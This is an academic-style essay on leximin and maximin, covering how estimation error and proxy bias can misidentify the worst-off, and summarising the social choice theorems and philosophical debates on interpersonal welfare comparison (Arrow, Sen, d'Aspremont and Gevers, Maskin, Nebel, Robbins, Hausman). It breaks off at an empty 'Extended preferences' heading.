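# Leximin with uncertain welfare: interpersonal comparison, estimation error and finding the worst-off

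## Leximin and the welfare estimates it acts on

Leximin ranks options by the welfare of the people they affect, starting with the worst-off. The better of two options is the one whose worst-off person fares better. If the worst-off people fare equally well, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until there is a difference. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which words are sorted by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

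Welfare and well-being here both mean how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists often call the number that represents welfare "utility", and Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use utility and well-being as synonyms in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*.

Leximin requires knowing everyone's welfare, but decision-makers have only indirect evidence of it. A government office has tax records and survey answers, a hospital has charts and bills, and an AI developer has a log of which answers people liked. Applying leximin to estimates based on these records identifies the person with the lowest estimated welfare, who may not be the person with the lowest welfare. Whether and how such a mistake can be corrected depends on the kind of error in the estimates.

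### Maximin, leximin and a worked example

Maximin is the simpler rule. It compares options only by their worst-off person and picks the one where that person is best off. The word comes from decision theory, where it means choosing by the worst possible outcome. John Rawls made the idea famous in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know what place they would hold in it. According to a summary by the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2018), Rawls held that such people would take great care over the worst place, since any of them might have to spend a whole life there.

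Maximin leaves many ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates this with three distributions of welfare among three people: (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin ranks them equally because the lowest number is always 1, even though each distribution after the first makes someone better off than the one before and nobody worse off. Leximin ranks (1, 3, 6) highest and (1, 2, 5) lowest.

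Let $w_{(1)}(x) \le w_{(2)}(x) \le \dots \le w_{(n)}(x)$ be the welfare levels of the $n$ people in option $x$, listed from lowest to highest. Under maximin, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ whenever $w_{(1)}(x) \ge w_{(1)}(y)$. Under leximin, $x$ is better than $y$ when $w_{(m)}(x) > w_{(m)}(y)$ at some position $m$ and $w_{(h)}(x) = w_{(h)}(y)$ at every lower position $h < m$. If the two lists are identical, the options are equally good. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define leximin this way in slightly different notation.

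Suppose a town can pay for a bus route or a clinic, and the choice affects three residents, whose welfare is measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | From lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus route | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2, 4, 9 |
| Clinic | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 |

The worst-off person is at 2 under both options, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin then compares the second-worst-off person, who is at 5 with the clinic and 4 with the bus route, so by leximin the town should build the clinic. Neither Carla's 9 nor the bus route's larger total (15 against 13) affects this result.

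The worst-off person is Ana with the bus route and Ben with the clinic. Leximin compares positions, not named people, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Equality of What?* (1979), so the deciding comparison is between Ben's 4 with the bus route and Carla's 5 with the clinic. Judging that Ben with the bus route is worse off than Carla with the clinic requires level comparability (being able to say that one person is better or worse off than another), but not unit comparability (being able to say who gains more from a change).

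The sizes of the gaps don't matter either. In one of Sen's examples with two people, leximin ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1). He criticizes the rule for this and for giving no weight to the number of better-off people who bear the loss. Because only the order of the numbers matters, estimates can all be far too high without affecting leximin's ranking, provided that they keep everyone in the right order across people and across options, but an error of half a point can make the ranking wrong if it swaps two people.

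Leximin in terms of welfare differs somewhat from Rawls's proposal, which measured advantage by primary goods, things such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth that any rational person would presumably want. Rawls stated a lexical version of his principle, which *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* (Shenoy and Martin, 1983) sets out step by step, from the representative of the worst-off group up to the representative of the best-off. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) shows that he used "the least advantaged" to mean a group rather than one individual, perhaps everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, and that he conceded any boundary would be somewhat ad hoc. A group's average is easier to estimate than one person's welfare, because random errors in the estimates for its members partly cancel.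 But someone must still decide who belongs to the group, using only the same imperfect estimates.

### True welfare and its estimate

Here $w_i$ is the true welfare of person $i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ is the decision-maker's estimate of it. Theorists of leximin mostly work with a single set of numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers, for instance, define each person's utility as the planner sees it and take the planner's judgements as given, which is reasonable for studying what follows from those judgements. An agency also has to ask whether its judgements are correct. It has to forecast too, because a choice between options depends on how people would fare under each, and three of the six numbers in the table above describe the town under an option that will not be chosen.

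The simplest use of leximin avoids most of the forecasting. It involves a single grant that will benefit whoever receives it and harm nobody. If one person is strictly worse off than everyone else, leximin assigns the grant to that person, however small the benefit, because giving it to anyone else would leave the lowest welfare level unchanged. The decision then depends entirely on correctly identifying that person, and misidentification means treating someone else as the worst-off.

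One line of algebra shows where the estimate can go wrong:

$$\hat{w}_i = f_i(q_i) + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the measured quantity, $f_i$ is the function that converts it into a number for person $i$, and $e_i$ is noise, a random error with no consistent direction. If $q_i$ is welfare itself, $f_i$ is the same increasing function for everybody and $e_i$ is zero, then the lowest estimate belongs to the worst-off person. Each condition can fail separately.

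$f_i$ can differ between people who report the same number. Two friends may both rate a film 7 out of 10, though one loved it and almost never goes above 7, while the other gives a 7 to any film that doesn't bore her. The same happens when people rate pain, jobs and their own happiness, and the Happier Lives Institute, in *The comparability of subjective scales*, notes long-standing doubts about whether a given number means the same thing from one person to the next. Someone who dislikes giving low scores can be worse off than a neighbour and still report the higher number. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, observes that researchers often treat a step from 2 to 3 for one person as equal to a step from 5 to 6 for another. Leximin depends instead on whether the person who answers 2 is worse off than the person who answers 5.

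Noise pushes some estimates up and others down. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure twice in ten minutes will usually get two different readings, and HealthKnowledge's *Sources of variation, its measurement and control*, a public-health teaching text, lists blood pressure among the things that vary within one person. Answers about happiness also vary, and UT Arlington's *Measurement error and reducing measurement bias* points out that respondents in a good mood may give more positive ones. Noise causes trouble for a rule that selects the lowest estimate, because the person with that estimate probably has both low welfare and an estimate that noise has pushed too low. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

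The remaining fault lies in $q_i$. An artist with a large inheritance who sells two paintings a year has a tiny income, and an office that ranks people by income will count her among the poorest in town. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a similar wealthy artist to show how little of a person's social and economic position income may capture. Her income figure can be exact, and everybody's income is in the same currency, so neither noise nor a private scale explains the error. Income is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for her social and economic position.

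The opposite mistake, overestimating the welfare of someone who is badly off, is probably more serious for leximin, because it can conceal who is worst off. A man with a costly illness may have an ordinary income and a much harder life than his neighbours. Sen argued against Rawls that people's needs differ with their health, climate, working conditions and body size, so a measure that counts only goods is "partially blind". This was a moral objection to Rawls, who used goods themselves as the measure, but it becomes an objection about measurement for an agency that is concerned with welfare and has records only of goods.

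Differing scales and poor proxies are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. One could still describe the sick man's case as a difference in $f_i$, since his income turns into welfare at a worse rate than other people's. Correcting for differing scales requires evidence about how each person uses the numbers, such as everyone's rating of a common reference point, while fixing a poor proxy means measuring another quantity or adjusting the proxy for needs.

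### What more data can repair

Suppose two people have true welfare of 4 and 5, and each reading of their welfare has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average of $n$ readings for one person then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The middle column below gives the chance that the better-off person has the lower average. The last column gives the same chance when every reading of the worse-off person is also 2 points too high, whether because that person rates their own welfare generously or because the proxy overstates it.

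| Readings per person | Chance of choosing the wrong person, noise only | Same, with a fixed error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 76% |
| 25 | 4% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With noise alone, patience pays. With the fixed error, more data makes the outcome worse, and the narrow margin of error around each average will make the mistake look like a solid finding. (Had the fixed error been half a point, less than the true gap between the two people, averaging would still have led to the right person.)

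Repeated readings of someone's height converge on the true height if the ruler is unbiased, as Jacobs and Wallach explain. A ruler marked as 12 inches that is really only 11, an example from the National Academies Press, makes everyone come out too tall, however many readings are taken. Penn State's statistics course likewise warns clinical researchers that a larger sample does not remove bias. If the agency used the short ruler on everybody, leximin would give the same results as with a true one, because the order of heights would stay the same. Its results would no longer be reliable if some people were measured with the short ruler and others with a true one, which is roughly the position of an agency whose respondents each have their own scale.

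A consistent measure of welfare can still mislead. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured welfare that comes from true differences between people, from 0 to 1. A common way to estimate it is to measure the same people twice and see whether the results match. But a person who always gives generous scores will do so both times, and the habit will be counted as a true difference in welfare. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish whether a measurement repeats from whether it captures the right thing, which they call validity.

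Averaging repeated measurements reduces only the errors that vary between them. Jacobs and Wallach recount a fault that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that counted a claimant's income over a one-month window starting on the date of the claim. Someone who received a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Measuring income over the same window again would give the same £2,000. Starting the window on another date would expose the error, and using a year of payslips would remove it. Similarly, if someone is asked about their happiness ten times on one bad afternoon, their mood distorts every answer, so averaging the answers doesn't remove the distortion.

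Welfare agencies face these problems when they decide which households receive a payment, and health planners when they decide which patients come first. Developers of AI systems now face them too. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a language model to maximise the utility of whichever group it serves worst. Reward models, which are trained on people's choices between AI outputs, estimate that utility by scoring how much people favour an output, so the group with the lowest score receives priority.

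## Theorems on the comparisons leximin requires

Giving priority to the group with the lowest score makes sense only if the scores of different groups can be ranked in a single order. In the 1970s economists worked out which rules need such an order. They changed the welfare numbers in ways that should make no difference, then checked which rules still ranked the options as before.

### Sen's framework

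In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining everyone's own ranking of the options into one ranking for society can meet four conditions. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) sets them out. The method must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another if the first is better for everyone. The order it gives two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. And it may not make anyone a dictator, meaning someone whose interests settle the ranking whatever happens to other people.

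Individual rankings show only how each person fares under one option relative to another. For the town choosing between a bus route and a clinic, they show that Ana is better off with the clinic and that Ben and Carla are better off with the bus route. They don't show whether Ben with the bus route is worse off than Carla with the clinic, the comparison that decided the choice under leximin.

Sen responded in 1970 by letting the method use more information. Each person $i$ gets a number $w_i(x)$ for their welfare in each option $x$. A complete list of these numbers is a profile, and a social welfare functional is a function that assigns a ranking of the options to every profile. Examples include leximin and utilitarianism, which ranks options by the sum of everyone's welfare.

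Some features of the numbers used to represent welfare may have nothing to do with welfare. If Carla's number is 8 and Ben's is 4, it doesn't follow that Carla is twice as well off, just as 8°C is not twice as warm as 4°C. An invariance condition specifies which rewritings of the numbers leave the information about welfare unchanged, and requires the social ranking to stay the same under all of them. The more rewritings a condition permits, the less information a rule can use. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare six such conditions, of which four matter most here.

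| Information available | Each number $w_i$ may become | What one can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | $\varphi_i(w_i)$, with a separate increasing function for each person | Nothing |
| Common ordinal scale | $\varphi(w_i)$, with the same increasing function for everyone | Levels |
| Common units, separate origins | $\alpha_i + \beta w_i$, with $\beta > 0$ | Gains and losses |
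| Full cardinal comparability | $\alpha + \beta w_i$, with $\beta > 0$ | Levels, gains and losses |

The first row describes Arrow's situation. *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, a later survey (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001), likens it to having a separate contour map for each person, which shows which way is up but not whether one person's hill is higher than another's. A common ordinal scale lets us rank heights across the maps, but it still doesn't show how steep the slopes are.

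If welfare has common units but separate origins, we can say that Ana gains more than Ben but never that Ana is worse off than Ben. Nebel suggests a reason to take this seemingly odd combination seriously. It seems to make sense that one person's preference for keeping a job is stronger than another's preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream, and one can believe this while doubting that their levels of welfare can be compared.

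The two remaining conditions add nothing to Arrow's situation. One of them allows each person's gains to be compared with that person's other gains, but not with anyone else's. If the order of two options depends only on those two options, each person contributes just two numbers. Blackorby and Bossert show that any increasing rewriting of those two numbers is also a linear one, because a straight line can pass through any two points. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by all linear rewritings must therefore be unaffected by all increasing ones too.

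The other condition gives everyone a common zero but separate units. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that this is no better, because the common zero can be moved. Adding 1 to everyone's numbers and then multiplying the first person's by 11 moves the first person's zero up by 11 and everyone else's by only 1.

Under each of these conditions, a given kind of comparison is possible either for everyone or for no one. Pivato (2009) models cases in between in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

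### Rewriting one example

Suppose option $x$ gives two people welfare of 1 and 8, and option $y$ gives them 4 and 4. Option $x$ has the higher sum, but leximin ranks $y$ higher. The table shows how changing the numbers affects each verdict.

| Change to the numbers | $x$ | $y$ | Higher sum | Better by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 8 | 4, 4 | $x$ (9 against 8) | $y$ (lowest is 4 against 1) |
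| Square root of every number | 1, 2.83 | 2, 2 | $y$ (4 against 3.83) | $y$ (2 against 1) |
| 10 added to the first person's numbers | 11, 8 | 14, 4 | $x$ (19 against 18) | $x$ (8 against 4) |
| Every number doubled, then 3 added | 5, 19 | 11, 11 | $x$ (24 against 22) | $y$ (11 against 5) |
| First person's numbers multiplied by 10 | 10, 8 | 40, 4 | $y$ (44 against 18) | $x$ (8 against 4) |

Taking square roots keeps all four numbers in order, so leximin still ranks $y$ first. But it shrinks gaps between high numbers more than gaps between low ones. The first person's gain from choosing $y$ falls from 3 to 1, while the second person's loss falls from 4 to 0.83, so $y$ now has the larger sum. Adding 10 to the first person's numbers instead changes leximin's ranking, because the second person is now the worst-off in both options. The ranking by sums stays the same because each person's gain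 or loss does. Multiplying the first person's numbers by 10 changes both rankings, so neither rule works without some comparison between people.

The table also shows which errors in an estimate are harmless. If a respondent overstates their welfare by the same amount in every option, the ranking by sums stays correct, but the leximin ranking can be wrong. Reward models can have this fault, since the zero point of their scores may be arbitrary. If everyone uses the same distorted scale, the leximin ranking stays correct, but the ranking by sums can be wrong. Each rule therefore needs information that the other does not, and an agency that measures changes in welfare well but levels badly has better information for utilitarianism than for leximin.

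### Why no comparison leads back to Arrow

Arrow's theorem still applies to Sen's numerical framework if each person's numbers can be transformed by a separate increasing function, because the numbers then contain only the information in individual rankings. D'Aspremont and Gevers restate Arrow's result this way, using two conditions besides invariance to these transformations. Independence means that the order of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two. Strong Pareto means that an option is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The only social welfare functionals that satisfy both conditions without interpersonal comparisons are dictatorships.

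A two-person case shows the difficulty, if one also assumes anonymity, the condition that it makes no difference who has which welfare level:

1. By anonymity, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good.
2. Since nothing is comparable between people, the first person's 2 may be rewritten as 3 while their 1 stays at 1. The second person's numbers don't change. The two options are now (1, 2) and (3, 1), and they must still be equally good.
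3. (2, 1) and (3, 1) are therefore both exactly as good as (1, 2), and so as good as each other.
4. But the first person is better off in (3, 1) than in (2, 1), and the second is no worse off, so by strong Pareto (3, 1) is better.

Anonymity is a stronger condition than the absence of a dictator, which is all Arrow needed, but it's hard to see how a public agency could give up anonymity. Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable principles for ranking social options need some kind of interpersonal comparison.

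### Comparable gains and the sum of welfare

When people's welfare scales share a unit but have separate origins, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the same three conditions (independence, strong Pareto and anonymity). D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this with an argument adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

The proof is short, and the example illustrates it. The lists (1, 8) and (4, 5) have the same total. Because each person's origin is arbitrary, subtracting 1 from the first person's numbers and 5 from the second person's doesn't change how the lists rank. This leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0), which are equally good by anonymity, so (1, 8) and (4, 5) are equally good too. By strong Pareto, (4, 5) is better than (4, 4), so (1, 8) is also better than (4, 4), as utilitarianism implies. With more people, the proof repeats the sorting and subtracting until both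 lists contain only zeros.

The subtraction discards the fact that the first person started out much worse off. Critics often object that utilitarianism is indifferent to how welfare is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the invariance condition builds this indifference in. Anyone who accepts the condition has agreed that levels don't count, so the theorem gives little support to utilitarianism for someone who thinks levels can be compared.

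### Comparable levels and the choice between extremes

With a common ordinal scale, d'Aspremont and Gevers add a condition called separability, which requires that people whose welfare is the same in both options not affect how those options rank. Under common units this condition followed from the others, but here it has to be assumed.

Suppose that only two people are affected by a choice, that their interests conflict, and that one of them is worse off than the other in both options. Moving from (1, 8) to (4, 5) is such a case, since the worse-off person gains 3 and the better-off person loses 3. Moving from (1, 1000) to (1.01, 2) is another, with a tiny gain set against an enormous loss. Both have the same order:

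$$\text{worse-off before} < \text{worse-off after} < \text{better-off after} < \text{better-off before}$$

Suppose a choice raises the worse-off person from 1 to 4 and lowers the better-off person from 8 to 5, so that the gain equals the loss. An increasing function can send 1 to 1, 4 to 1.01, 5 to 2 and 8 to 1000, which makes the gain 0.01 points and the loss 998. On a common ordinal scale the two cases contain the same information, so a rule must decide them in the same way. If it favours the worse-off person in the first case, it must also do so in the second. Separability extends this to cases that include people the choice doesn't affect, whose levels could otherwise influence the result.

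Three possibilities seem to remain: the worse-off person's interest always decides, the better-off person's interest always decides, or such changes are always neutral. Strong Pareto rules out the last. If moving from (1, 8) to (4, 5) were neutral, moving from (1, 8) to (3, 5) would be neutral too, because the four welfare levels are ranked in the same order. Then (4, 5) and (3, 5) would be equally good, although one person is better off in the first and nobody is worse off.

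That leaves extreme equity, under which the worse-off person always takes priority, or extreme inequity, under which the better-off person does. The first leads to leximin and the second to leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person, then to the next best-off, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with a "minimal equity" condition that rejects it. Leximin is then the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity and invariance on a common ordinal scale.

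A condition about two people can give one person priority over thousands because its cases can be chained together. Suppose four people have welfare levels (1, 10, 10, 10). Extreme equity ranks (1.1, 3, 10, 10) as better than that, (1.2, 3, 3, 10) as better again, and (1.3, 3, 3, 3) as better still. In each step the first person gains 0.1 and one other person loses 7. The whole sequence therefore counts as an improvement, although three people lose 7 each and one person gains only 0.3. The chain can be extended to more people.

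The two-person condition goes back to the economist Peter Hammond. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, defines Hammond equity as the condition that a change doesn't make things worse overall if it narrows the gap between two people by raising the worse-off one and lowering the better-off one, and affects nobody else. Extreme equity is stronger because it requires such a change to be an improvement. Hammond equity alone is compatible with maximin, and even with a rule that ranks all options as equally good.

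Once extreme equity is in place, the derivation of leximin uses no invariance condition at all. Someone with perfect knowledge of everyone's gains and losses could still accept extreme equity on moral grounds and arrive at leximin. There are thus two quite different cases for the rule, one from what is fair and the other from what is known. The second is weaker than it looks, since it also needs separability, and a common ordinal scale leaves other options open without it. Blackorby and Bossert report that if continuity replaces separability, and strong Pareto is relaxed so that it covers only changes that benefit everyone, the remaining rules are those that look at a single fixed position. Maximin is one of them, but so is ranking options by the welfare of the median person. (Continuity means, roughly, that small changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.)

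### Whether leximin needs less information

Rawls thought that giving priority to the worst-off made comparison easier. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) wrote that the difference principle, his rule for social and economic inequalities, "asks less of our judgments of welfare". It requires comparing people only once, to find the least advantaged group. After that, one needs to know only which arrangement is better for a representative member of that group, not how much better it is or how far that person is from everybody else.

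Rawls made a similar point about primary goods, his measure of advantage. Income and authority have to be weighed against each other to form an index, but he held that the exact weights matter only for the least advantaged. Better-off groups often have more of every good that is unequally distributed, so they rank higher under any weights.

This reduces the number of comparisons needed, especially when the same group is worst-off under every option. If unskilled workers would be worst-off under either of two tax systems, one can compare the systems from their position without comparing people any further. But if one system leaves unskilled workers worst-off and the other leaves small farmers worst-off, someone has to judge whether the workers under the first are worse off than the farmers under the second. The bus route and the clinic were a case of this kind. Leximin's tie-breaks can also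 require further comparisons.

Rawls's argument also depends entirely on identifying the right group, and he called defining it "the serious difficulty". He assumed that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities are within the normal range, which leaves out people like the man with an ordinary income and a costly illness. Besides the cutoff at half the median, he considered using the means of an unskilled worker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes that he later defined the group as the lowest income class. The definition also affects how much information is needed. Tungodden and Vallentyne show that the difference principle can become aggregative if the group includes people somewhat above the lowest level. Gains to some members can then offset losses to others, so one must again compare the sizes of gains.

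d'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument from cheapness and rejected it. Gathering information costs something, they wrote, so one may be tempted by leximin because a common ordinal scale appears to demand less than common units do. In their view the saving is "illusory", because once comparisons between people are allowed at all, full cardinal comparability is the only natural assumption. They offered this as an opinion, without a proof. The thought is presumably that anyone able to judge that Ben is worse off than Carla has some idea of how much worse off he is.

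Their later survey counts the cases that each kind of information can distinguish. With $n$ people, $s$ options and no ties, individual rankings alone can distinguish $(s!)^n$ cases, and a common ordinal scale can distinguish $(ns)!$. For three residents and two options, that is 8 cases against 720. With comparable gains the number is infinite, because the ratio of two people's gains can take any value. So level comparability provides much more information than Arrow's setting, though it stops well short of measuring amounts.

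Sen (1976) expected people to agree much more readily on who is better off than on a numerical measure of welfare. That seems right for large gaps. Most people would agree that a homeless teenager is worse off than a healthy professor, but few would want to say by how many points. It is less convincing for two people near the bottom, whom leximin requires us to rank. People may disagree as much about which of them is worse off as about how much welfare each has.

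Leximin requires comparisons of welfare levels between people, but not of welfare differences. The strongest claim against this apparent advantage comes from Ng (1984), *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences*, which argues that, under "very general conditions", anyone who can compare levels between people in general can also compare differences. If so, it is a mistake to think that someone who has only an ordering of welfare levels can apply leximin.

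A simple case, separate from Ng's own proof, shows how comparable welfare levels could make welfare differences comparable too. Suppose Carla's possible levels range as widely as everyone else's, and it is meaningful to say that her step from 2 to 4 is as large as her step from 4 to 6. If levels are comparable between people, measuring Carla's gains is then enough to measure everyone's. For example, someone who rises from Carla's level at 2 to her level at 6 gains twice as much as someone who rises from her level at 2 to her level at 4.

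The extra assumption about Carla is essential. A common ordinal scale alone allows the square roots in the example, which preserve every comparison of levels but reverse the comparison between the first person's gain and the second person's loss. Level comparisons can't imply difference comparisons without some further condition, so Ng's result depends on whether his conditions hold. Jean-Yves Jaffray disputed the result in a 1985 comment, "Interpersonal level comparability does not imply comparability of utility differences", and Ng's 1989 reply kept his original title.

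Even if Ng is right, leximin still makes no use of welfare differences. But we could no longer argue for leximin on the grounds that a decision-maker who can compare welfare levels has too little information to use any other rule.

### Full comparability

If both levels and gains are comparable, missing information no longer explains the choice between the two rules. d'Aspremont and Gevers ended their 1977 paper by asking which rules would then be possible. Robert Deschamps and Gevers answered a year later by proving that, for three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity leave only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total welfare whenever the totals differ.

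Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), found that adding continuity leaves only utilitarianism. Continuity and separability together imply that a rule must add up some function $g$ of each person's welfare, and anonymity makes $g$ the same for everybody. Finally, $g$ must be a straight line, because any other function would let some rankings reverse under changes that full comparability permits, such as adding 100 to all the numbers. In the running example, if $g$ is the square root, which gives extra weight to gains at the bottom, $y$ beats $x$ by 4 to 3.83. After 100 is added to all the original numbers, the totals of the square roots are 20.44 for $x$ and 20.40 for $y$, so $x$ beats $y$.

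The only differences between the two rules in Maskin's table are that leximin fails continuity and utilitarianism fails equity. Sakamoto shows that no improved version of leximin can satisfy both. By Hammond equity and strong Pareto, $(1+\varepsilon, 2)$ is better than (1, 3) for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking, then requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 3), but by strong Pareto it is worse.

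Continuity matters more when welfare is estimated than when it is known exactly, because a sudden jump in the ranking means that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the decision. Someone who knows everyone's exact welfare may accept such jumps for the sake of equity.

Sakamoto also shows that weakening the separability condition widens the choice beyond these two rules. The weaker condition admits rules that give each position a weight, with larger weights for lower positions. If the lowest level counts double, $y$ scores 12 in the example and $x$ scores 10. If the second person's welfare in $x$ rises from 8 to 12, $x$ scores 14 and wins. Such a rule is continuous and gives the worst-off priority, though not absolute priority. But it requires comparisons of both levels and gains, and an unaffected person's welfare can influence the result by changing who occupies which position.

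### Welfare levels without numbers

Nebel questions whether invariance conditions follow from limits on information. If all the numbers in a profile double, the unit may have been halved, with no change in anyone's welfare, or everyone may be twice as well off. Sen noticed that the conditions do not distinguish these cases.

Nebel therefore removes the numbers and ranks distributions of the welfare levels themselves, as one might talk about masses without choosing between grams and pounds. Since there are then no units to change, a transformation that sends each level to another is a real change in how people's lives go, and it takes a moral argument to show that the ranking must stay the same under that change.

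This allows rules other than leximin and leximax, as Nebel shows with a rule called Headcount-then-Leximin. It prefers the option with more people above a special level $\theta$, and applies leximin if the numbers are equal. The rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, and it uses only the order of levels. In the example, if $\theta$ is 5, $x$ has one person above it and $y$ has none, so $x$ is better. Suppose that lives at level 4 improve to level 6 and other lives stay the same. The levels are still in the same order, but $y$ now has two people above $\theta$ and becomes better. The rule therefore breaks the invariance condition without measuring amounts of welfare. Nebel compares it to a rock collector who wants only minerals above a certain grade on the Mohs hardness scale, which doesn't make that scale more than an ordering.

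Maskin had allowed for a similar possibility, citing Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of welfare below which misery dominates. He accepted that full comparability, as he defined it, would be too strong in that case.

The utilitarian theorem also changes. If levels aren't comparable between people, it makes no sense to imagine two people swapping levels, so anonymity has to be restated in terms of swapping gains and losses. Nebel proves that this condition and strong Pareto yield utilitarianism without any invariance condition, which makes the argument look nearly circular.

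One reply to Nebel is that people may be able to judge welfare only by comparing one life with another. If so, nobody could detect a change that left all these comparisons intact, or know which lives were above $\theta$, and the correct ranking might be unknowable. Nebel accepts this possibility, since a moral truth need not be discoverable and strong Pareto alone could still rank some options. He grants that rules without special levels are simpler and that this counts in their favour.

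A public agency has to act on a ranking, so it is less free to accept one that it cannot know. Suppose its estimates are all 2 points too high. This error does not change leximin's ranking, but it can change the ranking under Headcount-then-Leximin. With $\theta$ at 5, estimates of (3, 10) for $x$ and (6, 6) for $y$ put $y$ ahead, although $x$ is better on the true numbers, (1, 8) and (4, 4). Using a special level requires knowing how well off people are in absolute terms.

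## Arguments over whether welfare levels can be compared

The theorems assume, without proving, that welfare levels can be compared. As Pivato points out, anyone who rejects this assumption can dismiss the conclusions, and many economists have rejected it.

### Robbins and the evidence about other minds

The best-known rejection of interpersonal welfare comparisons came from the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1932 that nobody can measure by introspection what goes on in another person's mind, so there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes this alongside a similar passage by William Stanley Jevons. Jevons wrote that, for all we know, one mind may be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but we could never discover the difference if it were more sensitive to everything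 in the same proportion.

Robbins thought interpersonal comparisons of welfare "purely normative", according to Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, but he accepted that normative analysis had an important role in economics and did not want economists to give up such comparisons altogether. On this view, an agency can still apply leximin, but it can claim only to have decided whom to treat as worst-off, not to have discovered who is, and there is no true level of welfare against which its estimates could be wrong.

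According to List, even complete evidence about people's choices would not show how one person's welfare compares with another's. A full record of someone's choices would reveal only how they rank their options. Choices between gambles would also reveal how large each of their gains is relative to their other gains.

Suppose a brain scanner gives a reading that rises whenever a person's welfare rises, and two people both have a reading of 40. They are equally well off only if welfare produces readings in the same way in both. The first person might have ten times as much welfare as the second but a brain that produces a tenth of the reading for the same welfare, and every observation would be the same. Even with an ideal instrument, comparing people's welfare therefore requires an assumption that the readings cannot test.

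Some people accept that assumption as a fact because they think feelings depend on brain states in the same way in everyone. The economist John Harsanyi defended it as sound scientific method, arguing that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, there is no good reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the sceptic's answer that science gives no reason to postulate anything here, including sameness.

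List's own position is close to Harsanyi's and draws on an analogy with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers say and do. People still translate, because conventions pick out one translation. The convention that like signs indicate like feelings could pick out one system of welfare comparisons in the same way. This seems reasonable, because a sceptic who thinks no comparison of feelings has any basis can't even say that a patient who has surgery under anaesthetic suffers less than another who has it without.

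### Hausman on preference satisfaction

Economists often avoid the question of feelings by treating welfare as preference satisfaction. On this theory, a person's life goes better the more closely the world matches their preferences, whether or not they feel satisfied. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in "The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons" (1995) that the theory provides no acceptable common scale for comparing different people's welfare.

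Hausman's examples involve two people, Ira and Jill. If their preferences are only orderings, we can say that Ira is worse off than Jill when he is at the bottom of his ranking and she is not at the bottom of hers, and we can make a similar judgement about the top. But if both are somewhere in the middle, we can't compare them, because an ordering contains no distances. Counting the options above and below each of them doesn't help, since the count depends on how finely one divides the options and becomes infinite once gambles are included.

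Preferences between gambles can show how far apart the lives in a person's ranking are. Suppose Jill is indifferent between her life and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best life she can conceive of and a 30% chance of the worst. If the best life counts as 1 and the worst as 0, hers is at 0.7. Ira is indifferent when the chance of his best life is 40%, so his life is at 0.4 and he counts as worse off. Hausman argued that anyone who takes the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare literally has to compare people by this "zero-one rule". At the bottom of their rankings, Ira and Jill would each have no satisfaction of their preferences, so neither could have less than the other. Someone who says that Jill's worst life is worse than Ira's must be using another notion of welfare.

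But the rule gives strange results. Ira and Jill may have similar homes, equally good health and the same cheerful mood, yet Ira may score lower only because he has imagined a more splendid life. Leximin would then give him priority. Hausman took this as a reason to reject the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. His argument leaves open whether welfare can be compared if it is understood in some other way.

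In a 1996 critical note, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. Weintraub also objected to Hausman's premise that a conception of welfare is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because the same premise could be used against other plausible conceptions.

### Extended preferences

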